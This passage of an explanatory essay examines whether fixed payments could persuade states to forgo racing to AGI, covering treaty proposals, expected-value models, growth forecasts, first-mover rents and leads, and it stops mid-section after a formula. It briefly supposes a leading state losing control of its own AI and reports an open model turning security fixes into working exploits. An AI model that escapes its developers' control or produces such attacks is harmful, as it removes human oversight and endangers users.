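# Extreme AGI payoffs and whether finite compensation can buy restraint

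## Why might no finite payment be enough to stop a state from seeking AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in virtually all such work. Many AI companies openly aim for superintelligence, and most of the leading ones are in the United States and China. Debates about states often use the two terms interchangeably, because an AGI that could do AI research might quickly lead to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting development before such an AGI exists, for that reason. Other people want their own country to reach AGI first. If being first would bring almost unlimited wealth or power, it is hard to see what payment could persuade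 a state to hold back.

For a state, restraint means forgoing or delaying the most advanced AI in a way that other states can verify. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that shows what this could involve. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed ceiling, so states would be giving up something their companies can already do. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan forgoes useful AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and gives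 up the American lead.

A state that bears such costs may want something in return. The draft treaty offers hesitant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions in reserve. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things that leading states or companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and part of the profits. One motive they give is to make "losing" an AI race seem less damaging, which should make the race somewhat less intense. Arms control offers a precedent. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and may use nuclear power, an arrangement that a speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI,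 describes as "compensation".

Some of these offers are fixed payments, where the parties set an amount in advance that stays the same whatever AGI turns out to be worth. Others are shares, which are claims on a set fraction of whatever AGI yields. The argument below is about fixed payments.

### The argument and who makes it

Call everything that the first state to build AGI would gain by being first the prize. The argument then runs:

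1. The prize is close to unbounded.
2. The state has a real chance of winning it.
3. The state weighs outcomes by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability.
4. The payment is fixed and finite.
5. So no payment is enough.

The first premise, that superintelligence would let its owners dominate everyone else, comes from advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote this line as the clearest statement of the view. Aschenbrenner also called the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which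 reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In September 2026, when a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Nine days later he told the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

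None of this quite amounts to an unbounded prize. The industrial revolution brought enormous but finite gains, and a president who expects larger gains need not expect unlimited ones. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* comes closer to describing an unbounded prize, suggesting that a win could mean "using the whole resources of the lightcone for your values", where the lightcone is the part of the universe that a civilisation could ever reach.

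Analysts who strongly oppose the race often describe the prize in much the same way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the payoffs "strictly winner-takes-all" and puts the second state's share at about zero. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a game "where the prize is, theoretically, the world", but it makes Tan's argument in nearly the same words, so the two are hardly independent sources. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Katzke and Futerman accept a decisive military advantage only for the sake of argument. They say it would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and some way to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent.

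In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three rival companies to estimate how much of the urge to race comes from the prize rather than from impatience or indifference to shared danger. When they race, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months. In the baseline case, Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe from racing to the contest for the prize, averaging over two ways of doing the accounting. This fits the first premise but supports it only weakly, because Gan assumed the racing speed and then chose the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that the model would reproduce it. The result shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain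 such a race. The model also leaves out border defense, which matters to states but not to companies.

The second premise seems to hold for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Most other governments have a much smaller chance of being first, so the argument applies less strongly to them.

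The third premise comes mainly from modellers. Tan describes the United States and China as "risk-neutral", meaning that each values a gamble at its average payoff. If the state that deploys second gets nothing, a state in his model has reason to deploy AGI ahead of its rival once the value of AGI, multiplied by the probability that it works safely, exceeds the cost of building it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise reduces the race to strategic moves between two actors. Such simplifications make the mathematics manageable, but they are not evidence of how cabinets decide. The reader who brought up the lightcone added that "actual decision-makers don't make decisions with utilitarian math". Even Katzke and Futerman, who take states to be rational, have them put survival first, and a state that does so may not value gambles by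 their average payoff.

### What the state would ask for

To get from the premises to a price we need one more idea. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the chooser. It need not rise in step with money or power: a second billion may matter less than the first. Write *u* for the state's utility, *w* for the wealth it has now, *V* for the prize, *p* for its chance of winning and *T* for the payment on offer. The state accepts if

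u(w + T) ≥ p · u(w + V) + (1 − p) · u(w).

The left side is the utility of holding back and taking the payment *T*. The right side is the expected utility of racing, where the state either wins and adds *V* to its wealth or loses and keeps what it had. The smallest *T* that satisfies the condition is the state's reservation price, the least compensation that would leave it, in its own judgment, no worse off for holding back.

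Take a state with wealth 100 and a 10% chance of winning a prize of 10,000. Suppose for now that it counts every unit equally, so that utility is just wealth. Racing gives it a 10% chance of ending with 10,100 and a 90% chance of staying at 100, which averages 1,010 + 90 = 1,100. To match that, the payment has to be 1,000, ten times everything the state owns. In general *w* drops out and the condition becomes

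T ≥ p · V.

The payment needed therefore grows in proportion to the prize. At the same odds *p*, it takes 10,000 to buy off a state seeking a prize of 100,000, and 100,000 if the prize is a million. Any finite payment *T* is too small if the prize is larger than *T*/*p*.

The 10,000 might be an average over very different futures. Suppose the winner has a 99% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 1% chance of gaining 901,000. The average is still 10,000, but the rare case supplies nine-tenths of it. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Our state would still ask for 1,000, and about 900 of that would be compensation for an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Negotiators haggling over the price would in effect be arguing about the odds of that outcome, for which they probably have the least evidence.

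The condition leaves out the expense of building AGI, which a state saves by holding back, and this lowers its price. The condition also assumes that the state's 100 is safe whether it loses the race or stays out. Much of the case for racing contradicts this assumption. Katzke and Futerman describe advocates of racing as driven by fear of a rival's victory, with no particular wish for expansion. Aschenbrenner, quoted in a forum post on *Against racing to AGI*, writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A state that thinks this way will want to know what its rival is going to do before it considers any payment. So the price of 1,000 applies only if the rival holds back too. A state that stopped alone would give up its chance at the prize and also face a new danger, and would presumably want compensation for both.

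### Three meanings of "no finite price"

People who say that no finite payment could buy restraint may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

One possible reason is that the prize is literally infinite. If it is, and the state values every unit of it equally, then the chance of winning times the value of the prize, *p* · *V*, is infinite for any chance above zero, and no finite offer is enough. A state with a one-in-a-million chance would then hold out for as much as the favourite, which is strange enough to cast doubt on the premise. But an infinite prize rules out every finite payment only if the state's utility can also rise without limit. If that utility has a ceiling, some finite sum will match a gamble on the prize, as long as the gamble can be lost and enough money can bring the state close to the ceiling.

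Or they may mean that the prize is finite but too large for anyone to buy out. Read strictly, the original argument then fails. A finite payment can always match a finite prize, and a payment equal to the whole prize gives the state for certain what racing gives it only with probability *p*. Calling the prize "close to unbounded" makes this easy to miss. Although a large enough prize can outweigh any given payment, no finite prize outweighs every payment. The practical problem is that buyers may not have enough money. If the only buyer can raise 500, it can't pay our state's price of 1,000, and the deal fails just as surely as it would with an infinite prize. But two such buyers could pay together, and if the state's chance of winning fell from 10% to 5%, one could pay alone.

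The last possibility is that the state will not accept any price. The acceptance condition puts the payment and the prize on the same scale, so enough of one always makes up for the other. A government that regards AGI as a matter of national survival may reject that comparison and so refuse a payment of 1,000,000 as readily as one of 1,000, even if the economic prize were quite modest. Security guarantees might change its decision, but better forecasts of what AGI will earn would not.

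Advocates and analysts don't always keep these ideas separate. Tan writes that states may perceive the cost of coming second as "infinite", yet his equations give AGI a finite value at every date. Aschenbrenner's talk of survival is closest to a refusal to sell. Trump's remarks fit either a very large prize or a refusal to sell, and his answer to a reporter's question about slowing down isn't enough to tell which.

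Each premise can fail separately. Whether the prize is nearly unbounded depends on how large the payoff could be, how fat its tail is, and whether the first state to build AGI would keep the gains or lose most of them to users, imitators and rivals. The premise that a state has a real chance of winning can fail if its odds are too poor or the risk of a disaster that ruins all sides is too high. The premise about expected value is the most open to question. Extra wealth and security may matter less to a state that already has plenty. Tiny chances of vast payoffs may deserve less weight than an expected-value calculation gives them, and negotiators may have good reason to discount what a state selling its restraint says about its prospects. Governments may not maximise expected value at all, or may refuse to put any price on sovereignty. The fixed payment is the only premise that negotiators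 can drop themselves, by offering a share of whatever AGI yields, but the state holding back would have to believe the promise.

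## How large could the payoff be, and is its tail really fat?

The best-known figure for the economic value of AGI is $13.5 quadrillion, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022). Russell supposed that AI would raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that only about one American in eight exceeds, which would increase the world's output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He then applied a discount rate of 5%, so that income counts for about 5% less with each year of waiting. At that rate, an extra $674 trillion a year for ever is worth 674 ÷ 0.05, or about 13,500 trillion dollars, today. The sum would fall to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology took ten years to spread, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it took twenty. By December 2025 Russell was using a figure of $15 quadrillion, according to Shortform's podcast summary *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

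Russell's calculation assumes no new inventions, only that AI would apply existing technology more effectively and at greater scale. But he chose the living standard "somewhat arbitrarily" and set political and economic obstacles aside, so the result is the value of reaching one goal, not a forecast. It also depends heavily on the discount rate, since the same income would be worth $8.4 quadrillion at 8% and nearly $34 quadrillion at 2%. If the extra income itself grew by 4% a year, the 5% rate would give $67 quadrillion. If it grew by 5% or more forever, the sum would be infinite, so a prize can look unbounded simply because of the growth rate someone has assumed.

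### Models in which growth explodes

Russell's economy grows tenfold and then stops. In other models growth keeps speeding up, because AI does the research that produces better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that developers already use AI to help write the code for new systems and to run experiments on improving them. Economists often describe this feedback with the equation

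dA/dt = k · A^r,

where *A* is the capability of AI, *k* is a constant and the left side is the speed at which capability rises. If *r* is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Take *r* = 2 and suppose that the first doubling takes a year. The next takes six months and the one after that three, so capability passes every finite level before two years are up. The technical name for this is a singularity.

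Two opposing effects determine whether *r* exceeds 1. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers *r*, but more efficient AI has the same effect as a larger research staff, which raises it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review of the economic literature that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not raise growth that much on its own. There is also a limit to how much research can be done in parallel. According to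 Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity*, this could postpone an explosion but probably wouldn't prevent one.

These infinities are not predictions, because modellers expect their equations to stop fitting at some point, just as a population grows exponentially only until it runs short of room. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He points out that each round of improvement takes some time, so however much each round adds, capability stays finite at every date unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching a singularity. Explosive-growth models therefore support a very large prize, but not an infinite one.

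### Models in which bottlenecks slow growth

The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come late, because he thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the slow-improving tasks that hold back everything else. A summary of his article, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), gives the historical evidence. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Growth didn't speed up even though a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

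Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the idea into a formula. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. With σ below 1, every task is essential and output stays finite. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would add just under a fifth. Even at 95% of the economy, output would rise only about 3.6-fold.

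Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks and the extra output pays for more research. If automation with AI follows the historical pattern in private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their earlier trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In that case incomes in this model, too, become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks (the "weak links") always need people. Because the definition of AGI covers only mental work, tasks like nursing or rewiring a house could remain weak links after AGI arrives, until robots can do them.

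These numbers come from a March 2026 draft and may change. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". In a July 2026 blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, Bayesian Investor cites 13% growth in 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, but expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier.

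Estimates from 2024 were much lower. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% larger by theirs. Both estimates cover AI's near-term effects, so they are weak evidence of what AGI would be worth.

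### What restraint would cost in years of output

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives the estimate closest to a price for restraint. It compares an economy in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers with one that keeps AI as a tool for people. Across 1,000 simulations running to 2045, the economy with agents grows faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and ends up about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with very rapid growth pull up the average, and the median difference in growth is 2.6 points. In some runs the economy with agents becomes several orders of magnitude larger, while in about 2% it does slightly worse.

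Sytsma calculates that giving up agents until 2045 would cost 1.2 to 2.8 years of 2025 output, depending on how much the planner dislikes risk. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion. If the gap in growth persists after 2045, the cost rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output. Restraint may only delay agents, however. Sytsma estimates that if agents could start replicating themselves a year earlier, the gain would be 0.6 years of output in the median run and 3.8 years at the 95th percentile, so a one-year delay should cost about as much. These estimates assume that the agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them smoothly, so Sytsma treats them as an upper bound.

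Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, by comparison, is nearly 180 years of world output. Much of the difference comes from the period each estimate covers and how it discounts future gains. Sytsma's main estimate stops in 2045 and uses an 8% discount rate, while Russell counts a tenfold gain that lasts forever.

### Why a decisive strategic advantage has no obvious price

The payoff discussed so far is extra output, but a state might want AGI mainly for power over other states. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the possibility that the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, gains such a lead and the future ends up "wholly determined by this first-mover". They claim that this is more likely with superintelligence than in more familiar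 circumstances, but not that it is likely.

Money is a poor measure of such an advantage. Only one state can dominate, whereas every country can get richer at once. Dominance isn't traded, so there are no market prices to check an estimate against. Money also keeps its value only while someone enforces property rights and contracts, and a dominant state could ignore both. If a state sold its restraint for 1,000, the winner might later be able to take the 1,000 back. In Tan's account, the loser gives up its military, political and economic sovereignty.

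The strategic payoff could be large even if the economic one is small. Weak links slow growth because every task has to go well, but an attacker needs to break only one link. Jones makes this point about misuse, with the example of an AI with superhuman software engineering skills that hacks the financial system. The same reasoning seems to apply to states. An AI that barely changed the growth rate might still be able to disable a rival's power grid or command network. However, a decisive advantage would also require the sudden leap in capability that Katzke and Futerman doubt.

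### How a fat tail produces an enormous average

Because the economic estimates run from a few per cent of output to infinity, their average depends on how quickly the odds fall as the prize gets larger. The standard way to model a fat tail is a power law. The prize is at least some minimum *x*, and the chance that it exceeds a larger amount *t* is (*x*/*t*)^α. The smaller the exponent α, the fatter the tail. At α = 2, a tenfold increase in the threshold makes it a hundred times less likely that the prize exceeds it, but at α = 1 only ten times less likely. The mean is

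αx / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

At α = 1, prizes between 1,000 and 10,000 add exactly as much to the mean as prizes between 10,000 and 100,000. Every higher tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the mean is infinite.

Suppose the winner gains at least 1,000. In the last column of the table below, any prize above 1,000,000 counts as exactly 1,000,000.

| α | Median prize | Mean, no ceiling | Mean, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
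|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,414 | 2,000 | 1,999 |
| 1.5 | 1,587 | 3,000 | 2,937 |
| 1.1 | 1,878 | 11,000 | 5,988 |
| 1.01 | 1,986 | 101,000 | 7,675 |
| 1 | 2,000 | infinite | 7,908 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | infinite | 62,246 |

The average prize of 10,000 in the running example corresponds to an α of about 1.11. The state there asks for a tenth of the mean, so if α falls from 1.1 to 1.01, its price without a ceiling rises from 1,100 to 10,100, although the median prize hardly changes. Negotiators who nearly agree on the median could therefore still be 9,000 apart on the price.

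Any ceiling on the prize makes the mean finite, and near α = 1 even a much higher ceiling raises the mean only modestly. With α at exactly 1, a ceiling of 1,000,000 lowers the price from infinity to about 790, and raising the ceiling to 10²⁰ times the minimum prize increases the price only to about 4,700. The ceiling matters far more at α = 0.5, because about half the mean in the table comes from prizes that reach it.

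Nobody knows how fat the real tail is, because there have been no AGI payoffs from which to estimate α. Sytsma's simulations have a long right tail, but it comes from the ranges he chose for his assumptions, several of which he labels "highly speculative" or "pure speculation". In Jones and Tonetti's formula, uncertainty about σ alone can produce a fat tail. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by half if σ is 0.5, more than triples it if σ is 0.75, and makes it infinite if σ is 1. Someone who thought every value of σ between 0 and 1 equally likely would calculate an infinite average gain, because the gains grow so quickly as σ approaches 1. Jones and Tonetti test their historical results only for values from 0.1 to 0.5, and within that range this tail disappears.

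Most of the fatness therefore seems to come from doubt about which model is right. Even 1% confidence in a model with infinite output makes the average infinite, whatever the other 99% looks like. The sensible response is to put a ceiling on that model, since its own users don't believe the infinity. (How far negotiators should discount what remains is a separate problem.)

### Physical limits on the prize

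Physical limits make the payoff finite, although it is large enough that people understandably call it unbounded. Bostrom and colleagues report that a civilisation from Earth could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars if it had self-replicating probes that travelled at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and met no other civilisations. They suggest that this could support something like 10³⁵ human lives. The same limit applies to power, since no state can control more than it can reach.

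Exponential growth would hit this ceiling surprisingly soon. An economy that already used all the energy of one star would need only about 66 more doublings to use the energy of 10²⁰ stars, which would take less than 1,200 years at 4% growth a year. In practice, distance would slow growth much earlier, because even at the speed of light the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time.

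Most of these resources would also arrive very late. At Russell's discount rate of 5%, the output of 10²⁰ stars a thousand years from now is worth less today than a tenth of one star's output. That is still enormous by today's standards, but it is a very small part of the undiscounted total. A state that didn't discount the future would count the full amount. Bostrom and colleagues think more people might become that patient if they expected superintelligence to extend their lives enormously. Whether a state would value the last star as much as the first depends on its utility function.

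### Can a smaller buyer afford a finite price?

Even a finite price could be almost as hard to pay as an infinite one, because buyers must pay it out of today's economy, while the prize comes from a much larger future one. On Russell's figures, a permanent claim on all of the world's current output would be worth about $1.5 quadrillion ($76 trillion a year discounted at 5%), or roughly a ninth of the prize. A state with only a 10% chance of winning would ask for $1.35 quadrillion, and paying it would take nearly nine-tenths of the world's current output, permanently.

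Sytsma's main estimates are closer to what governments could raise. If the buyer's economy is the same size as the seller's and the payments run for twenty years, discounted at his rate of 8%, covering 1.2 years of output would take about 12% of the buyer's 2025 output every year, and covering 2.8 years would take about 29%. These prices assume that the seller would otherwise be certain to get AGI and its benefits. If it had only a 10% chance, and the loser got nothing, the price would be roughly a tenth of that, between 1% and 3% of output a year. That would be expensive, but a group of rich countries could pay it. The fact that the payoff is finite therefore makes compensation more feasible if the prize is worth a few years of output, but makes almost no difference if it is worth 180.

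Russell's figure also measures the gain to the whole world, but the calculation above assigned all of it to one state. If most of the gain went to users, imitators and rivals instead, the price of that state's restraint would fall in proportion.

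## Would the first state to build AGI keep the gains?

The first developer of a new technology can end up with very little of the large value it creates for the world. Users gain when they pay less than the technology is worth to them, imitators sell their own versions, and suppliers charge more for what the technology needs. The gains the first developer keeps are its first-mover rents. A state deciding whether to hold back from building AGI should count only these rents as the prize for being first, since it could enjoy many of AGI's other benefits as a user even if another country built it.

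### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 2.2% of the value their innovations create. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its price the same and take the savings as profit. If competitors copy the method, the price falls and the savings go to customers. Nordhaus compared productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and found that very little of the gain from higher productivity had turned into extra profit. He estimated that innovators start with about 7% of the gain, and judged that they lose around a fifth of their remaining share each year, which leaves them with less than 1% after ten years.

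If AGI followed this pattern, the winner in the running example would keep about 2% of the 10,000, or 200. With a 10% chance of winning, a state that counts every unit equally would then ask for 20 instead of 1,000.

Nordhaus's 2% is an average over half a century of innovations, most of them small, and AGI may be unlike any of them. The figure also describes firms, and a country keeps more than its leading firm does because wages, taxes and local suppliers' profits stay at home. Finally, the American firms in Nordhaus's data competed under the law, whereas a state with a decisive advantage might bomb its competitors' factories or conquer its customers.

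### Who profits when rivals can copy

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* explains why some innovators do much better than others. His main example of a loser is EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner, the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI began selling the scanner in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost the lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the business.

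Innovators do well when rivals can't copy them, as with the secret formula for Coca-Cola. They then have time to correct a poor first design and acquire whatever else they need. But Teece thinks such protection is rare, partly because competitors can "invent around" many patents at modest cost. Where copying is easy, an imitator can improve on the original before the industry settles on a standard design. De Havilland's Comet, a British jet airliner, entered service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707. But it had technical and commercial flaws, and the industry followed Boeing.

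Once an industry settles on a standard design, profits tend to go to the owners of what Teece calls complementary assets, meaning the factories, distribution networks and services that turn an invention into something people can buy. Owners of assets specialised to the innovation are in the strongest position, because the innovator can't easily go elsewhere.

AI seems fairly easy to copy by these standards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival can steal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or use distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. The best models also need specialised chips and enormous data centres, and these complementary assets are much scarcer. A state that controlled the supply of chips could therefore collect part of the gains from an AGI built elsewhere.

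### Do countries have to be first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in a 2024 book that great powers rise by spreading new general-purpose technologies through their economies, and that inventing them first matters much less. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses in most industries. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of the book and his reply.

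One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when the United States overtook Britain. Germany had many of the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry, so it should have become the leading economy if dominating a key industry were what counted. American manufacturers were learning to build products from interchangeable parts, using machine tools that cut metal to precise shapes. Similar tools could make guns, sewing machines and bicycles, so an improvement in one industry soon helped the others. Even in chemicals, Ding argues, the United States gained more by scaling up basic processes across many industries than Germany did from its breakthroughs. He attributes much of the difference to education and training that produced many ordinary engineers rather than a few stars.

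Ding makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, because computers spread further through the American economy. David Kang objects that Japan's population was too small. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China today. Daniel Drezner accepts the history but doubts that it helps anyone plan, because governments may not recognise a general-purpose technology until long afterwards and the economic benefits can take decades to arrive.

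Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the objection that bears most directly on AGI. They ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and could spread by replicating itself. Ding's theory depends on countries training enough engineers, and an AGI could supply the engineers itself. The leader could then apply AGI across its economy within a few years, but a follower with a copy would benefit just as much. Ding's history therefore supports a low price for restraint only if latecomers can get the technology. Wei and Solingen note that governments sometimes put up "political firewalls" against diffusion, and a state with AGI might refuse to sell it.

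### Short leads and falling prices

So far, no country has kept AI to itself for long. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have followed an average of seven months behind, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from the seven-month figure and thinks that states' reasons for signing a treaty may depend sensitively on this gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. American export controls on chips have not prevented China from following closely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites the models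 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that Chinese firms could build advanced AI despite the controls.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so their progress shows how soon a capability becomes available to everybody. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer lag may be the better guide, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

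Competition has also brought prices down. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which ran the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. In July 2026 the cheapest leading open model cost about 90% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A month later, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic, a leading American developer, more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

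A developer doesn't keep all its revenue, because it has to pay for the chips and data centres that run its models. If it rents them, Teece's theory predicts that their owners will take a large part of the gains. Customers who can switch to an open model also limit what the developer can charge. A country loses less to suppliers than a company does if those suppliers are domestic.

### Could a short lead become permanent?

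The best argument against this evidence is that it comes from a time when people still did much of the work of improving AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that the case for racing would be stronger if there were an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

In the earlier example of explosive growth, the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If one state is seven months ahead of another on this path, the follower's capability has not quite doubled by the time the leader's has quadrupled. Less than five months later, the leader's capability is twenty times its starting level, while the follower's has still not tripled. With ordinary exponential growth, doubling once a year, the leader would have stayed 1.5 times as capable as the follower throughout.

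Recent figures provide slight evidence of this. Open models lagged the frontier by four months on average, which corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, closing that gap would take about seven months. The frontier must have been advancing faster than 14 points a year, so a four-month lead was fairly large in capability.

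Military advantage may also spread to rivals more slowly than commercial value. A company has to sell its product to earn anything, which lets rivals copy it and compete on price, whereas a state could use AGI in secret. The lags above describe released models, and the true lead could be longer if developers keep their best systems to themselves, as The Cairo Review expects leading American companies to do. A state far enough ahead could also stop others from catching up by sabotaging their data centres or seizing chip factories. It might then keep nearly everything AGI yields, and it could gain even more by conquering other countries and taking what they already had.

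Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any one step in capability would be decisive. They suggest that a state with AI at capability level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind. The winner would therefore need a wide lead, and its rivals could try to prevent one. They could steal the leading model, since AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means keeping out the most determined efforts of well-resourced states. They could also sabotage or bomb the data centres that run the model. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a very clever AI would need time to manufacture. If an intelligence explosion did happen, the leader might lose control of its own AI, and then no state would dominate.

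They admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI might also help companies keep thieves out. Theft seems least reliable in the case that matters most, when the leader's AI is improving rapidly. If its capability doubles every few weeks, a rival that steals a model but has fewer chips would soon be far behind again. Sabotage doesn't have this weakness, as long as the rival acts in time.

The political scientist James Fearon goes further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that AGI would not let any state conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, an attacker would need either a near-perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed submarines,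 mobile launchers and hidden warheads at once. Such a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even an AGI couldn't reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country.

Fearon's argument is strongest for the United States and China, the states most likely to win the race. It is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon concedes that an AGI that could disable an enemy's communications and protect its own side's could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while, and that its first user might seize disputed territory. Some offensive capabilities will also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 open models were six to seven months behind closed ones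 in cyber capabilities. One of them, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

The compensation a government demands for restraint depends more on what it believes about AGI than on whether it is right. A state that expects the winner to rule the world will demand just as much for holding back even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, makes this point about stability, which he thinks depends on what leaders expect AGI to do.

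### How long a lead the argument needs

Write *c* for the capture rate, the fraction of AGI's total value that the winner keeps. A state that counts every unit equally will then hold back for a payment of

T ≥ p · c · V.

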